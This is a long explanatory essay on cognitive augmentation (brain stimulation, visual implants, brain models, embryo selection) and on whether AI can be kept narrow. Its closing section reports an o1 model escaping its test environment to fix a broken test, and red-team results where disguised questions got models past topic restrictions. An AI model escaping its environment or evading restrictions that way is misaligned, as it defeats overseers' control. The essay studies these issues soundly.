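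The true effect is probably smaller than 0.44. The average study had only about 23 participants, and a standard check suggested that small studies with poor results were missing from the literature, as happens when researchers do not publish failures. Badillo Goicoechea and colleagues consider the evidence of publication bias inconclusive, partly because their findings held when they removed outliers, but removing outliers cannot correct for unpublished studies. Riddle adds that the gains were measured on computerised laboratory tasks, and that whether they carry over to everyday memory is still unknown.

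Weak electrical stimulation is cheaper and easier to use at home, but the evidence is less consistent. Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of direct current in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Grover and colleagues (2023) pooled about a hundred studies of alternating current and found modest gains. New positive results keep appearing, often from small trials. For example, *Gamma tACS over the prefrontal and parietal cortices enhances episodic memory performance* (Honma and Nomura, 2026) reports on 51 healthy young adults, with 17 in each of two stimulation groups and a sham group.

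The inconsistency may arise because people need different doses. Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention*, used an algorithm to choose each person's dose. Healthy volunteers at home watched a simulated air-traffic display for rare signs of a collision while headgear delivered a randomly fluctuating current. From 290 sessions with 103 people, the algorithm learned how the best current strength depended on head size and on how well the person did without stimulation. The algorithm is a clear example of narrow AI for augmentation, because it can only recommend a current.

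The researchers then compared the personalised current, a fixed current and a sham in a double-blind test on new volunteers. Overall, stimulation made no difference (p = 0.77). When they split the volunteers by initial performance, the weaker half did better with the personalised current than with either alternative, while the stronger half did not benefit. The reported statistics imply only 23 people in the personalised group, so the positive result comes from roughly a dozen of them. Because the benefit appeared only in a subgroup, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

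The closest follow-up, a study of worried teachers, used the same type of algorithm but a different kind of current and a different goal. Ciobotaru and colleagues gave 38 new teachers one personalised session and one sham session each, without telling them which was which. The teachers worried less after both, with no significant difference between the two, so the device would have looked effective if the study had not included a sham session.

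In three of these studies, two with implants and one with headgear, stimulation mainly helped people who started from a low level. That would make it useful for treating poor memory or attention, but less useful for helping capable researchers solve hard problems. The magnetic studies are the main evidence against this, because healthy young adults gained about as much as patients did, although the improvement was in memory and not in reasoning.

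### Restoring sight

Vision is an easier target than memory because the eye and the visual areas of the brain are organised like maps. Stimulating one point produces a spot of light in a roughly predictable place, so engineers can try to draw a letter without knowing how the brain represents letters. Cochlear implants use a similar map of pitch in the inner ear and have given many deaf people useful hearing.

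The most advanced visual device is PRIMA, from the American company Science Corporation. It is for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. A surgeon places a chip two millimetres wide under the retina. Glasses with a camera project an infrared image onto the chip, which converts the light into small currents that stimulate the surviving retinal cells. Those cells pass the signal to the brain along the usual route.

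In the main trial, published by Holz and colleagues in 2025, 38 people received the chip and 32 completed a year of follow-up. Of these 32, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. Nineteen participants had serious side effects, most of which appeared within two months of the operation and then cleared up. The trial had no sham group, but expectation alone is unlikely to let people read letters they could not see before. Electronic zoom in the glasses accounts for part of the gain.

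Dina (2026) reports in *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* that PRIMA is now available in Germany. PRIMA has restored some reading ability to people who had lost it, but its image is coarse and has no colour, so it would not help someone with healthy eyes.

Neuralink's planned device, Blindsight, would bypass the eye. According to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026), a camera would send signals to an implant in the visual cortex, which would make the user see spots of light called phosphenes. This could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. But bypassing the eye also skips the processing that PRIMA leaves to the retina, and phosphenes do not simply combine into a picture as pixels do on a screen.

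On 3 December 2026 Musk said that the first human implantation of Blindsight, Neuralink's vision implant, was imminent. Neuralink had then released no data from a human implant and had no registered trial for vision. The images in its video of what Blindsight might show were probably simulations. Neuralink also hopes to help people blind from birth, which may be harder because their visual cortex has developed without sight.

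### Plans to avoid implanted electrodes

Merge Labs, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to build a high-capacity connection to the brain without placing electrodes in it. It has said it plans to use molecules to interact with nerve cells and ultrasound to carry signals in and out. In one possible design, doctors would use gene therapy to make selected cells produce a protein that responds to ultrasound. An ultrasound pulse from outside the brain could then activate those cells without activating their neighbours, which an electrode cannot do. But the therapy would have to reach the right cells safely, and might be difficult to reverse.

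So far these are aims. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), an announcement by one of the company's backers, contains no results from animals or people. OpenAI says that AI will speed up the research and help to interpret a user's intentions from "limited and noisy signals". Both could be valuable, but neither determines what a device should write into the brain.

Another company, Subsense, hopes to put magnetic particles into the brain through the nose and control them with coils in a cap. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), the company is still doing preclinical work, including experiments on mice, and the cap it has shown is a non-working mock-up.

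### Uploading skills and knowledge

Jiang argues against the hope that a good enough interface would let people acquire a skill without practising it, because a skill involves more than the brain. Playing the piano also depends on the hands, the muscles, the sense of touch and the response of the keys, and practice adjusts all of these to one another. If a device copied a pianist's brain activity into a beginner, the pattern would still be suited to the pianist's hands. Similarly, cyclists stay upright by continually sensing and correcting small errors, and a stored pattern cannot make those corrections in advance for a different body on a different bicycle.

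Jiang thinks stimulation might give learners richer feedback, help them correct errors sooner, and guide the changes that practice makes in the brain. Beginners would still have to practise, though perhaps for less time.

Jiang deliberately leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts. Knowing the boiling point of ethanol, for example, does not depend on the shape of a person's hands. Much of what a researcher needs, such as the ability to debug a program or judge a proof, falls between factual knowledge and physical skill. These abilities take practice but very little physical coordination, so Jiang's argument does not rule out transferring them, but these trials do not suggest how to do it.

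*Delaying memory decline* describes a 2013 experiment in which researchers took firing patterns from the hippocampus of trained rats and used them to stimulate untrained rats, whose working memory then improved. A pattern from one brain can therefore be of some use in another. But better working memory is a general benefit, and the experiment does not show that the untrained rats received any specific knowledge.

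Transferring a fact between people would be harder, because a fact is useful only if it connects with other things the person knows, and each brain may store those differently. Hampson's and Roeder's teams derived their patterns from each patient's own recordings. That method would not work for a new fact, because researchers could record the right pattern only after the person had learned it. They would instead need a model of the person's brain accurate enough to predict how it would represent something the person had never encountered.

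## AI models of the brain and the genome

AI models can predict how parts of the brain respond to new pictures and sounds, but none can yet predict how a person's brain would represent an unfamiliar fact. Researchers are starting to use these models to decide where to stimulate the brain. Other models use DNA to predict how well people will do on intelligence tests. Both kinds of model help researchers look for ways to change the brain, and the people who might benefit never use the models themselves.

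### Predicting brain activity

The most detailed model of this kind covers part of the mouse brain. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025) showed videos to mice whose neurons glowed when active, and filmed thousands of these cells at once through a window in the skull. They then trained a neural network to predict each cell's activity from the video the mouse was watching.

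The network has four parts. One uses the direction of the mouse's eyes to estimate what the mouse could see. Another tracks running and pupil size, which reflect how alert the mouse was. A large core turns the video into visual features, and the last part gives each neuron its own set of weights on those features. The core learned from more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons.

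For a new mouse, the researchers froze the core and fitted only the other three parts. With less than 30 minutes of recordings, the model scored 0.65 on unseen videos, where 1 is the best possible score given the noise in the data. A network trained only on the new mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. The model also did better on kinds of image absent from its training, such as drifting stripes and moving dots. For neurons that respond strongly to lines at a particular angle, the model's estimate of that angle was typically within about 4 degrees of the measured one.

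Models of the human brain have to work with coarser data. Most use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, lags several seconds behind neural activity and averages over huge numbers of neurons. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin et al., 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model from Meta. It passes a film through existing AI models for video, sound and language, and converts their internal numbers into predicted brain activity. The researchers trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others.

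TRIBE v2 could predict a new group's average response without any scans from that group. In the cleanest data, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice that of a typical member's own scan. The researchers could adapt it to an individual using up to an hour of that person's scans. It also reproduced the results of some classic experiments. For example, when given pictures of faces, it predicted activity in the region known to respond to faces.

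High accuracy on such tests may be weaker evidence about the brain than it seems. *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, including a retrained TRIBE v2, on people whose data were not used in training. Among the models that also received the person's last eight brain measurements, a simple linear formula generally beat the neural networks. Over short intervals, the formula did almost as well without any information about the film. Blood flow changes slowly, so each measurement resembles the one before. In the team's simulations, a slower blood response kept predictions accurate for longer even though the neural activity was identical. When models received only information about the film, the complex ones did better on two of the three datasets.

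Companies are also building models from electrical recordings of the brain, which are faster than MRI but less precise about location. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Israeli company Hemispheric trained its model, Descartes, on 250,000 hours of recordings from more than 100,000 people. Descartes is meant to help doctors assess conditions such as depression after a 15-minute headset test, and nobody has proposed using it to make healthy people more capable.

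### From prediction to intervention

A good model lets a designer try thousands of stimulation sites on a computer before stimulating a real brain. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tested this approach in two macaques with electrodes in an area that responds to complex objects. They used a network whose artificial neurons lie on a flat sheet, with neighbours responding to similar things, as in the real cortex. They matched each electrode to a spot on the sheet by comparing responses to the same images. They then simulated a current at each spot and tried the most promising sites in the monkeys, whose task was to choose which of two pictures matched one they had just seen.

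The predicted and actual shifts in the monkeys' choices correlated at 0.53, although the model overestimated the size of the shifts. In a second experiment, stimulation moved one monkey's choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043). The team could not repeat this with the other monkey because its implant's signals had deteriorated. If the method works in people, it might one day let a blind person see a face or a tool, where current implants produce only spots of light.

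Brain models might also help doctors decide which patients to treat with brain stimulation. *Predicting Neuromodulation Outcome for Parkinson's Disease with Generative Virtual Brain Model* (2026) reports that a model could distinguish patients who benefited from stimulation from those who did not, in groups of 51 and 55 patients. A designer could also run a model backwards to search for an input that would produce a desired pattern of brain activity. But *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) reports that the answer is typically ambiguous, because different inputs can lead to the same predicted response.

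A more basic difficulty is that most human models learn from people who are lying still and watching something. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain why such recordings may not reveal what stimulation would do. In simplified form, their equation is

*change in activity = internal dynamics + b × stimulation + noise*

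where *b* is how strongly a particular brain reacts to stimulation. In an ordinary recording the stimulation is zero, so *b* has no effect on the data. Two people could produce identical recordings, and the same pulse could leave one unaffected and push the other into a different state.

The researchers simulated this by training two identical neural networks, one on systems left alone and the other on systems that had been pushed. Given only two to five measurements of a new system, the second network was better at predicting how that system would respond. The simulated systems had one variable and no measurement error, so the experiment illustrates the logic but doesn't show how large the problem is in a real brain. Mehrer's team avoided part of the problem by using earlier stimulation experiments to estimate what a current does to nearby cells.

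The gap is wider for drug designers. Most drugs that affect thinking act on receptors, the molecules through which neurons receive chemical signals. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that models such as TRIBE v2 do not directly explain how receptors give rise to the activity they predict. Designers therefore cannot use these models to predict what would happen if a drug blocked a particular receptor.

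Even a model that predicted the effect of every pulse and drug would not show which effects make a person more intelligent. Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing explanation over performance*, tried to predict general intelligence from how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. In their main sample of 610 adults, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.31, which accounts for about 10 per cent of the differences between people. Leaving out any one of the brain's major networks made no significant difference, because the others carried much of the same information, so the results give a designer little guidance on where to intervene. These patterns of activity might also result from years of education or practice, in which case copying them would not produce the ability.

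### Polygenic scores and embryo selection

Embryo selection requires only prediction, because it doesn't change the brain or the DNA. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate a weight for each variant by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A person's polygenic score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the number of copies of the variant the person carries. The methods are closer to traditional statistics than to language models, and the resulting system is very narrow, since it outputs only one number per genome.

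Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate the scores, and the parents can implant the embryo with the highest. The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo from the same parents is approximately

*expected gain = expected maximum of n standard normal draws × 15 × √(variance explained / 2)*

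The first term is the expected lead of the best of *n* embryos over the average, in standard deviations, and is 1.54 for ten embryos. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points. The formula divides by two because genetic differences between siblings have only half the variance of those in the whole population. With ten embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance in intelligence, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points.

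| Variance explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.0 |

Returns diminish both as the number of embryos grows and as the score explains more variance. Going from ten embryos to twenty increases the gain by only about a fifth, and doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance.

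Published estimates differ mainly in how good a score they assume. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points, which corresponds to a score that explains half the variance. They still expected the impact over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit at 9 points, assuming that common variants explain about a third of the variance. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the scores available at the time.

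In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that the limit is lower than enthusiasts think. Many scores work partly by picking up differences between families, such as wealth, that correlate with certain genes. Embryos from the same parents do not differ in this way, so a score should be judged by how well it predicts differences between siblings. Gusev uses a large sibling study to put the most that a score could explain at 14 per cent, which gives a gain of about 6 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. The best score available when he wrote explained 4.9 per cent.

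A commercial score published in 2026 comes much closer to that limit. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, each standard deviation increase in the score predicted a test result 0.355 standard deviations higher, which means the score explained about 13 per cent of the variance. The test had only 13 questions, so luck affected the results. Correcting for this and including American siblings raises the figure to 0.45, or 20 per cent of the variance. The correction is reasonable because selection would change a child's ability, not their luck on the test. At 0.45, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 7 IQ points. But the developers have kept their method secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce the score.

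These numbers are consistent with Scott Alexander's report in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025) that the company Herasight advertises gains of 6 to 9 points, depending on the number of embryos. In practice, many couples would gain less, because ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number and parents have to use the next embryo if the top-scoring one fails to implant.

A small rise in average IQ has a larger effect at the extremes. If every child came from the best of ten embryos, chosen with a score that explains 20 per cent of the variance, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 210. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction who imagines offering parents a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". Such outcomes would still be rare for any one family, so a country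 that wanted many more exceptional scientists would need a large share of its parents to take part.

### Repeated selection, gene editing and drugs

Shulman and Bostrom thought the gains could become very large if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select the best of ten embryos, grow eggs and sperm from its cells, combine them with those of other selected embryos and select again, without waiting for each generation to reach adulthood. They estimated that five rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Scientists have bred mice from eggs and sperm made this way, but human use would require proof that the cells are safe. The genetic scores used to select embryos would also have to remain accurate for combinations of variants that no living person has.

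Gene editing would not be limited to the variants an embryo inherits from its parents. But it requires knowing which variants cause a difference, and a polygenic score often does not show this. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a score may give weight to a variant only because it is usually inherited with the causal one. This does not matter when parents are choosing between embryos, but editing a variant that is not causal would have no effect. AI models that predict how a change in DNA alters gene activity could help to identify the causal variants.

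Raising IQ this way would also require many edits. If each added a tenth of an IQ point, it would take 70 successful edits to match the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos. Each edit would also carry some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere. Doctors already use gene editing to treat a few diseases, but mainly ones caused by a single gene.

In adults, the editing molecules would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, and then reach billions of cells. Many of the relevant genes probably act mainly while the brain is forming, so changing them later might have little effect. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence*, a forum post that proposes enhanced brains as an alternative to AI, also expects altering adults to be harder and to achieve less.

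Drugs can reach an adult brain, and people can stop taking them. AI can help chemists predict the shape of a receptor, design molecules that fit it, and discard those likely to be toxic. It helps less with choosing the receptor, because nobody knows which one to target to improve reasoning. The existing drugs that Bostrom and Roache reviewed give only modest gains.

### Delays that AI cannot remove

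AI can shorten researchers' computer work and help them choose what to test, which could reduce the time developers waste on treatments that fail in trials. But each trial still has to run long enough to show the treatment's benefits and harms. A drug that people would take for decades might have side effects that appear only after years.

Detecting small benefits also requires large trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 3 IQ points, researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups. A better model of the drug could not reduce that number, though better tests of ability could reduce it somewhat.

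Interventions on embryos have the longest delay. Even if AI produced a perfect polygenic score tomorrow, a child born in 2027 would not finish a doctorate until the mid-2050s. Nobody could confirm directly that selection had worked until the children were old enough to take reliable tests. MIRI hopes that smarter researchers could solve the alignment problem. It says in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that AI focused on biotechnology might speed up enhancement, but that the researchers would then need years or decades to solve the problem.

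### Objections to genetic selection

Critics say the benefit is too small to justify the trouble. Gusev notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the two results differ by 8 points on average, more than the gain he calculates from selection. The comparison is a little unfair, because testing errors cancel out over time, while a difference in ability would last for life. Alexander, who discloses a conflict of interest, replies that 6 points would take someone of average IQ roughly 25 per cent of the way to a typical Ivy League student's score, and that the extra cost is modest for couples already using IVF. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that the technique is not yet ready for clinics.

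Selecting for one trait can also change others. For example, genetic variants associated with higher intelligence are also associated with a slightly higher risk of anorexia. Alexander responds that parents do not worry about a higher risk of anorexia when their child gets into Harvard, and that selection only picks from existing natural variation. The developers of the 2026 score checked it against 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable associations, such as fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. However, they compared children from different families, so some of these may reflect upbringing.

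Gusev is also cautious because, in one British analysis, the genetic effects on a child's own intelligence and the effects linked to the parents' genes tended to run in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.59. He thinks an unidentified bias in the studies is a more likely explanation than genes really reversing their effect from one generation to the next. Such a bias could also distort the scores.

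Access would be unequal in two ways. IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States, where it accounts for only 2 to 3 per cent of births. Scores also work best for people of European descent, who make up most of the research samples. The 2026 score's association with ability was only 66 per cent as strong among African Americans as among European Americans. Martschenko and Trejo refer to the film *Gattaca*, in which society divides into genetic haves and have-nots.

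Defenders expect prices to fall, as they did for mobile phones and DNA sequencing, and suggest that governments could pay. Their argument about prices is stronger for the DNA analysis than for IVF. Alexander concedes that the price of IVF has barely fallen in 25 years. More data from other populations should narrow the gap in accuracy, if the institutions that hold the data agree to share it.

Many people also associate genetic selection with the eugenics of the early twentieth century, when governments sterilised people they considered unfit. Defenders reply that parents would now choose for themselves. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that this difference would hold. He criticises John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who judge enhancement by its consequences but also want people to be free to refuse it. He argues that if the consequences matter so much, it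 is hard to see why a government should not pressure those who refuse.

In *Great minds think different*, Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) favour leaving most decisions to well-informed parents, with a few simple laws to prevent serious harm. They also worry that parents might all choose similar minds for their children, making society less varied. Keeping the government out would not remove all pressure on parents. Alexander accepts that couples who could conceive naturally might come to feel they must go through IVF, with its weeks of hormones and minor surgery, so that their children can keep up.

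## Whether such AI can be kept narrow

Some augmentation systems, such as polygenic scores and speech decoders, are narrow by construction. Others, such as assistants and tutors, run on general AI. Anyone who wants augmentation without increasingly capable general AI needs a rule for telling acceptable systems from dangerous ones, and a way to keep acceptable systems from becoming dangerous.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

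In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) identifies dangerous AI by three properties. Autonomy is acting without much human direction, generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it does them. Only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and Aguirre wants AI development to stop before machines do too.

He worries least about systems with only one of the properties. AlphaGo is highly intelligent, but only at Go. A program that bids in auctions acts alone but can do little else, and a small language model is general but not very capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, predicts that they will need "major efforts to manage" and calls them only "probably, in principle" manageable, provided they stay about as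 powerful as the best systems of early 2025. General models have improved so much since then that today's assistants may no longer meet that condition.

The means of augmentation fall in different places on this scheme:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech decoder | Low | Very low | High at one task |
| Polygenic score | None | None | Modest at one task |
| Closed-loop memory stimulator | High, since it times each pulse | None | Low |
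| Tutor built on a general model | Low | High | High |
| The same model working as an agent | High | High | High |

The decoder in the home study includes a large language model, but only to rank candidate sentences. The last two rows are the difficult cases because both use the same underlying model.

### Why the best narrow products use general models

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the most competent AI in almost any field is now a general system. The best models for programming can also answer questions about Roman history and recipes. Tutoring adds another reason for generality, because even an algebra tutor has to interpret whatever a confused student types. The algorithm that chose programming exercises in Taipei was narrow, but it relied on a general chatbot to talk to students.

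Some narrow skills may also require broad training. Michaud and his co-authors gave small neural networks strings of ones and zeros and trained them to determine whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions was odd or even. None of 40 networks learned this from two billion examples. When the training also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the original task, most of them within 200 million examples. The networks apparently solved the small problems first and then combined the answers.

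The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car does not have to learn from a large library of text. Nobody knows how many useful skills resemble the 16-position problem. If a general model's ability is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should be able to extract the few they need. But if that ability comes from one general method of reasoning, a narrow system may never be as good as a general one, even at its own task.

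### Ways to narrow a general model

The easiest method is to tell the model what it may discuss. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 sets of instructions for roles such as a bank helper or a medical scheduler. It first asked off-topic questions openly, then disguised the same questions as requests the assistant was supposed to handle.

| Model | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
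|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% |

A reminder after each question to follow the original instructions raised Llama's second figure to 85 per cent. But one failure could lead to others. In one test, Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69 to 3 per cent after it had answered just one. Newer models would probably do better, but instructing a model not to discuss physics doesn't remove the physics it has learned, and whoever writes the instructions can allow the subject again.

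Developers can instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but this usually suppresses the knowledge without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo such changes within a few hundred steps.

Keeping the knowledge out from the start works better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce language models without medical knowledge. They used a small classifier to mark medical words and word fragments in the training text, then hid these from the model. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two medical exams, and filtered models made errors in open-ended answers, such as calling bone cysts a type of bacteria. The largest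 model lost a little ability in biology, but tests detected no loss in subjects further from medicine.

Filtering was also harder to undo than a leading method of removing knowledge after training. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as much text. O'Brien's team filtered out text related to biological weapons and found that their models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. They observed no loss of unrelated ability. However, the models could still use the missing information if they were given it, for example through a search engine, so a developer would have to restrict the model's tools as well as its knowledge.

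These are good results for anyone who wants a general model without one dangerous subject, but an algebra tutor for the narrow-AI proposal would need a model that had lost nearly everything except one subject. The abilities that make an agent dangerous, such as planning and persistence, are also harder to filter than medicine, because the text that teaches them has no distinctive vocabulary. Both experiments used small models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so they do not show how well filtering would work in frontier models. Rathi and Radford did find that filtering became more effective as their models grew.

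Another approach is to start with a general model and keep only the useful part. Michaud and colleagues deleted parts of a small Llama model and retrained the rest on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this seemed to work better than training a small model from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python, which suggests that the model had no separate region for Python skills. The team did not test the smaller models on anything but Python, so those models may have kept many unrelated abilities.

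In the team's toy networks, brief retraining often partly restored an unwanted skill. It did not when the researchers had first trained the network on only the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer connections. This is encouraging, but the networks were tiny.

### Tools and agents

Even a model that keeps its general knowledge might be safe if it only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no goal of its own to maximise. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

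*Tools versus agents* describes Karnofsky's distinction between two kinds of AI. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and expected the same of general AI. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might list killing everyone alongside curing every disease, and a person could reject the first plan.

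This safeguard depends on the person understanding the plan. A summary might leave out a serious drawback, and people check a tool less once they trust it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI is itself one of its user's most powerful resources. A tool that searches honestly for the most effective plan may therefore recommend that the user let it act, and the user might agree.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would lose to agents even if they were safe. The first reason is speed. If a person takes up a fixed part of the time a process needs, then however fast the machine becomes,

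*greatest possible speed-up = 1 / the person's share of the original time*

If human approval takes half of a trading system's time, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. Customers also usually want results rather than advice.

Gwern's second reason is that agents should be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next will learn more than one that only receives data. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can. The argument is weaker in practice, because an agent has to learn when acting is unhelpful, and its mistakes may do damage. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the shift from tools to agents.

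Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a model in which general capability comes from many AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from a single tool or agent. To design a bridge, for example, one service might calculate loads, another estimate costs and a third look for faults, and none would need a lasting goal of its own. Services could act quickly within their tasks, which answers part of Gwern's argument about speed. But Drexler did not claim that this would make agents harmless or prevent anyone from building them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

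As of late 2026, Gwern's economic prediction has largely come true for general models. The leading ones routinely work as agents. Agents extracted the data for Vaccaro's second meta-analysis, and one ran all the experiments in TasteVal. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI say that companies build agents because customers want them. Services have also become common, but usually in the form Aguirre describes, with one general model at the centre calling on narrower ones. Drexler proposed many of the same parts, but his design was supposed to be safer because it had no general model at the centre.

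The evidence on intelligence also mostly supports Gwern. Companies improved their models' reasoning by training them to work through many steps and rewarding success. Aguirre reports that GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78 and 88. These models choose how to use their computation, much as Gwern expected, but they can still be set up only to answer questions. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will stay limited to this, because they think training for effectiveness makes a model more driven. They cite a case in which o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

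Some researchers reply that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict fixed data, and that agency is a small addition. If they are right, developers can leave agency out without losing much intelligence, but others can easily add it later.

Gwern's argument about speed is much weaker for the narrower means of augmentation. He treats the person as a delay, which is reasonable when a company wants a finished program or a profitable trade. But a speech decoder needs its user's input, and a tutor is useful only if the student does the learning. Predictors of protein structure have also remained tools, although an agent can use one as easily as a biologist can. The pressure to build agents is therefore greatest for assistants, whose users mostly want the work done.

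### Two routes back to general AI

Narrow research might also help someone build general AI. For example, a brain model good enough to guide stimulation might reveal how people learn so much from so little data, and AI companies could copy the method.

So far, ideas in this kind of work have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. Meta's TRIBE v2 is built on existing AI models, and the mouse model does not explain how visual cells learned to respond as they do. AI companies have made rapid progress without a detailed theory of the brain, so the extra risk from neuroscience is probably small now. That risk would grow if a pause limited computing power, because more efficient learning methods would then be one of the main ways left to advance AI. Embryo selection largely avoids the risk because it needs no model of how the brain works.

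If a chip implanted in someone's brain made that person vastly more intelligent, the chip might be doing most of the thinking. Its makers could then run the chip without the person, and they would have built general AI.

One reply is that a device could supply a capacity that is useless without the rest of the mind. Extra working memory, for example, might let a mathematician consider more parts of a proof at once, even though the memory chip could not prove anything. Genetic enhancement adds no chip. The reply is sound for those cases, but it limits what the implant can contribute, and no existing device expands working memory this way. Implants that restore speech or stimulate memory do not reason for their users. An ordinary AI assistant can already do much of the user's reasoning without surgery, so the concern applies to assistants today more than to implants.

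Measuring Di Santi and Florida's three scores on a wide range of problems could help settle particular cases. If the device alone did nearly as well as the pair, most of the ability would be in the device.

### What a boundary could measure

A rule based on what a product is for would be easy to evade, since a general model sold as an algebra tutor would pass. A better rule would be based on what the system can do. Testers could remove the system's usual restrictions, give it problems from many fields, and set a maximum score for fields other than the one it is meant for. Refusing to answer would not count as inability, so most tutors built on general models would fail.

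The second measurement would be how much it costs to make the system general again:

*retraining ratio = cost of making the system general / cost of training an equally capable general model from scratch*

The ratio is close to zero for a tutor restricted only by instructions and close to one for a speech sound decoder, whose network offers almost no head start. Filtered models would fall somewhere between, though published results can make them look more secure than they are. The attack that O'Brien's models withstood used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion on which the models were originally trained. It also aimed to restore one subject rather than general ability, and a company with a large budget could try far harder.

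Autonomy needs its own measure, such as the number of consequential steps a system can take without human approval. The limit would have to depend on the task. A memory stimulator may deliver hundreds of pulses without approval because each pulse can do only one thing, whereas a general model with access to a bank account could do serious harm in a single step.

Keep The Future Human asks for a stronger guarantee: a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already provide such probabilities for other dangerous equipment. Lei and colleagues' refusal rates are numbers of this kind, but they cover only the questions tested. The team later got GPT-5 to answer a forbidden programming question by disguising it further. Mathematical proof could rule out such failures, but it currently works only for fairly short programs and simple properties, such as whether a person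 can always switch the program off.

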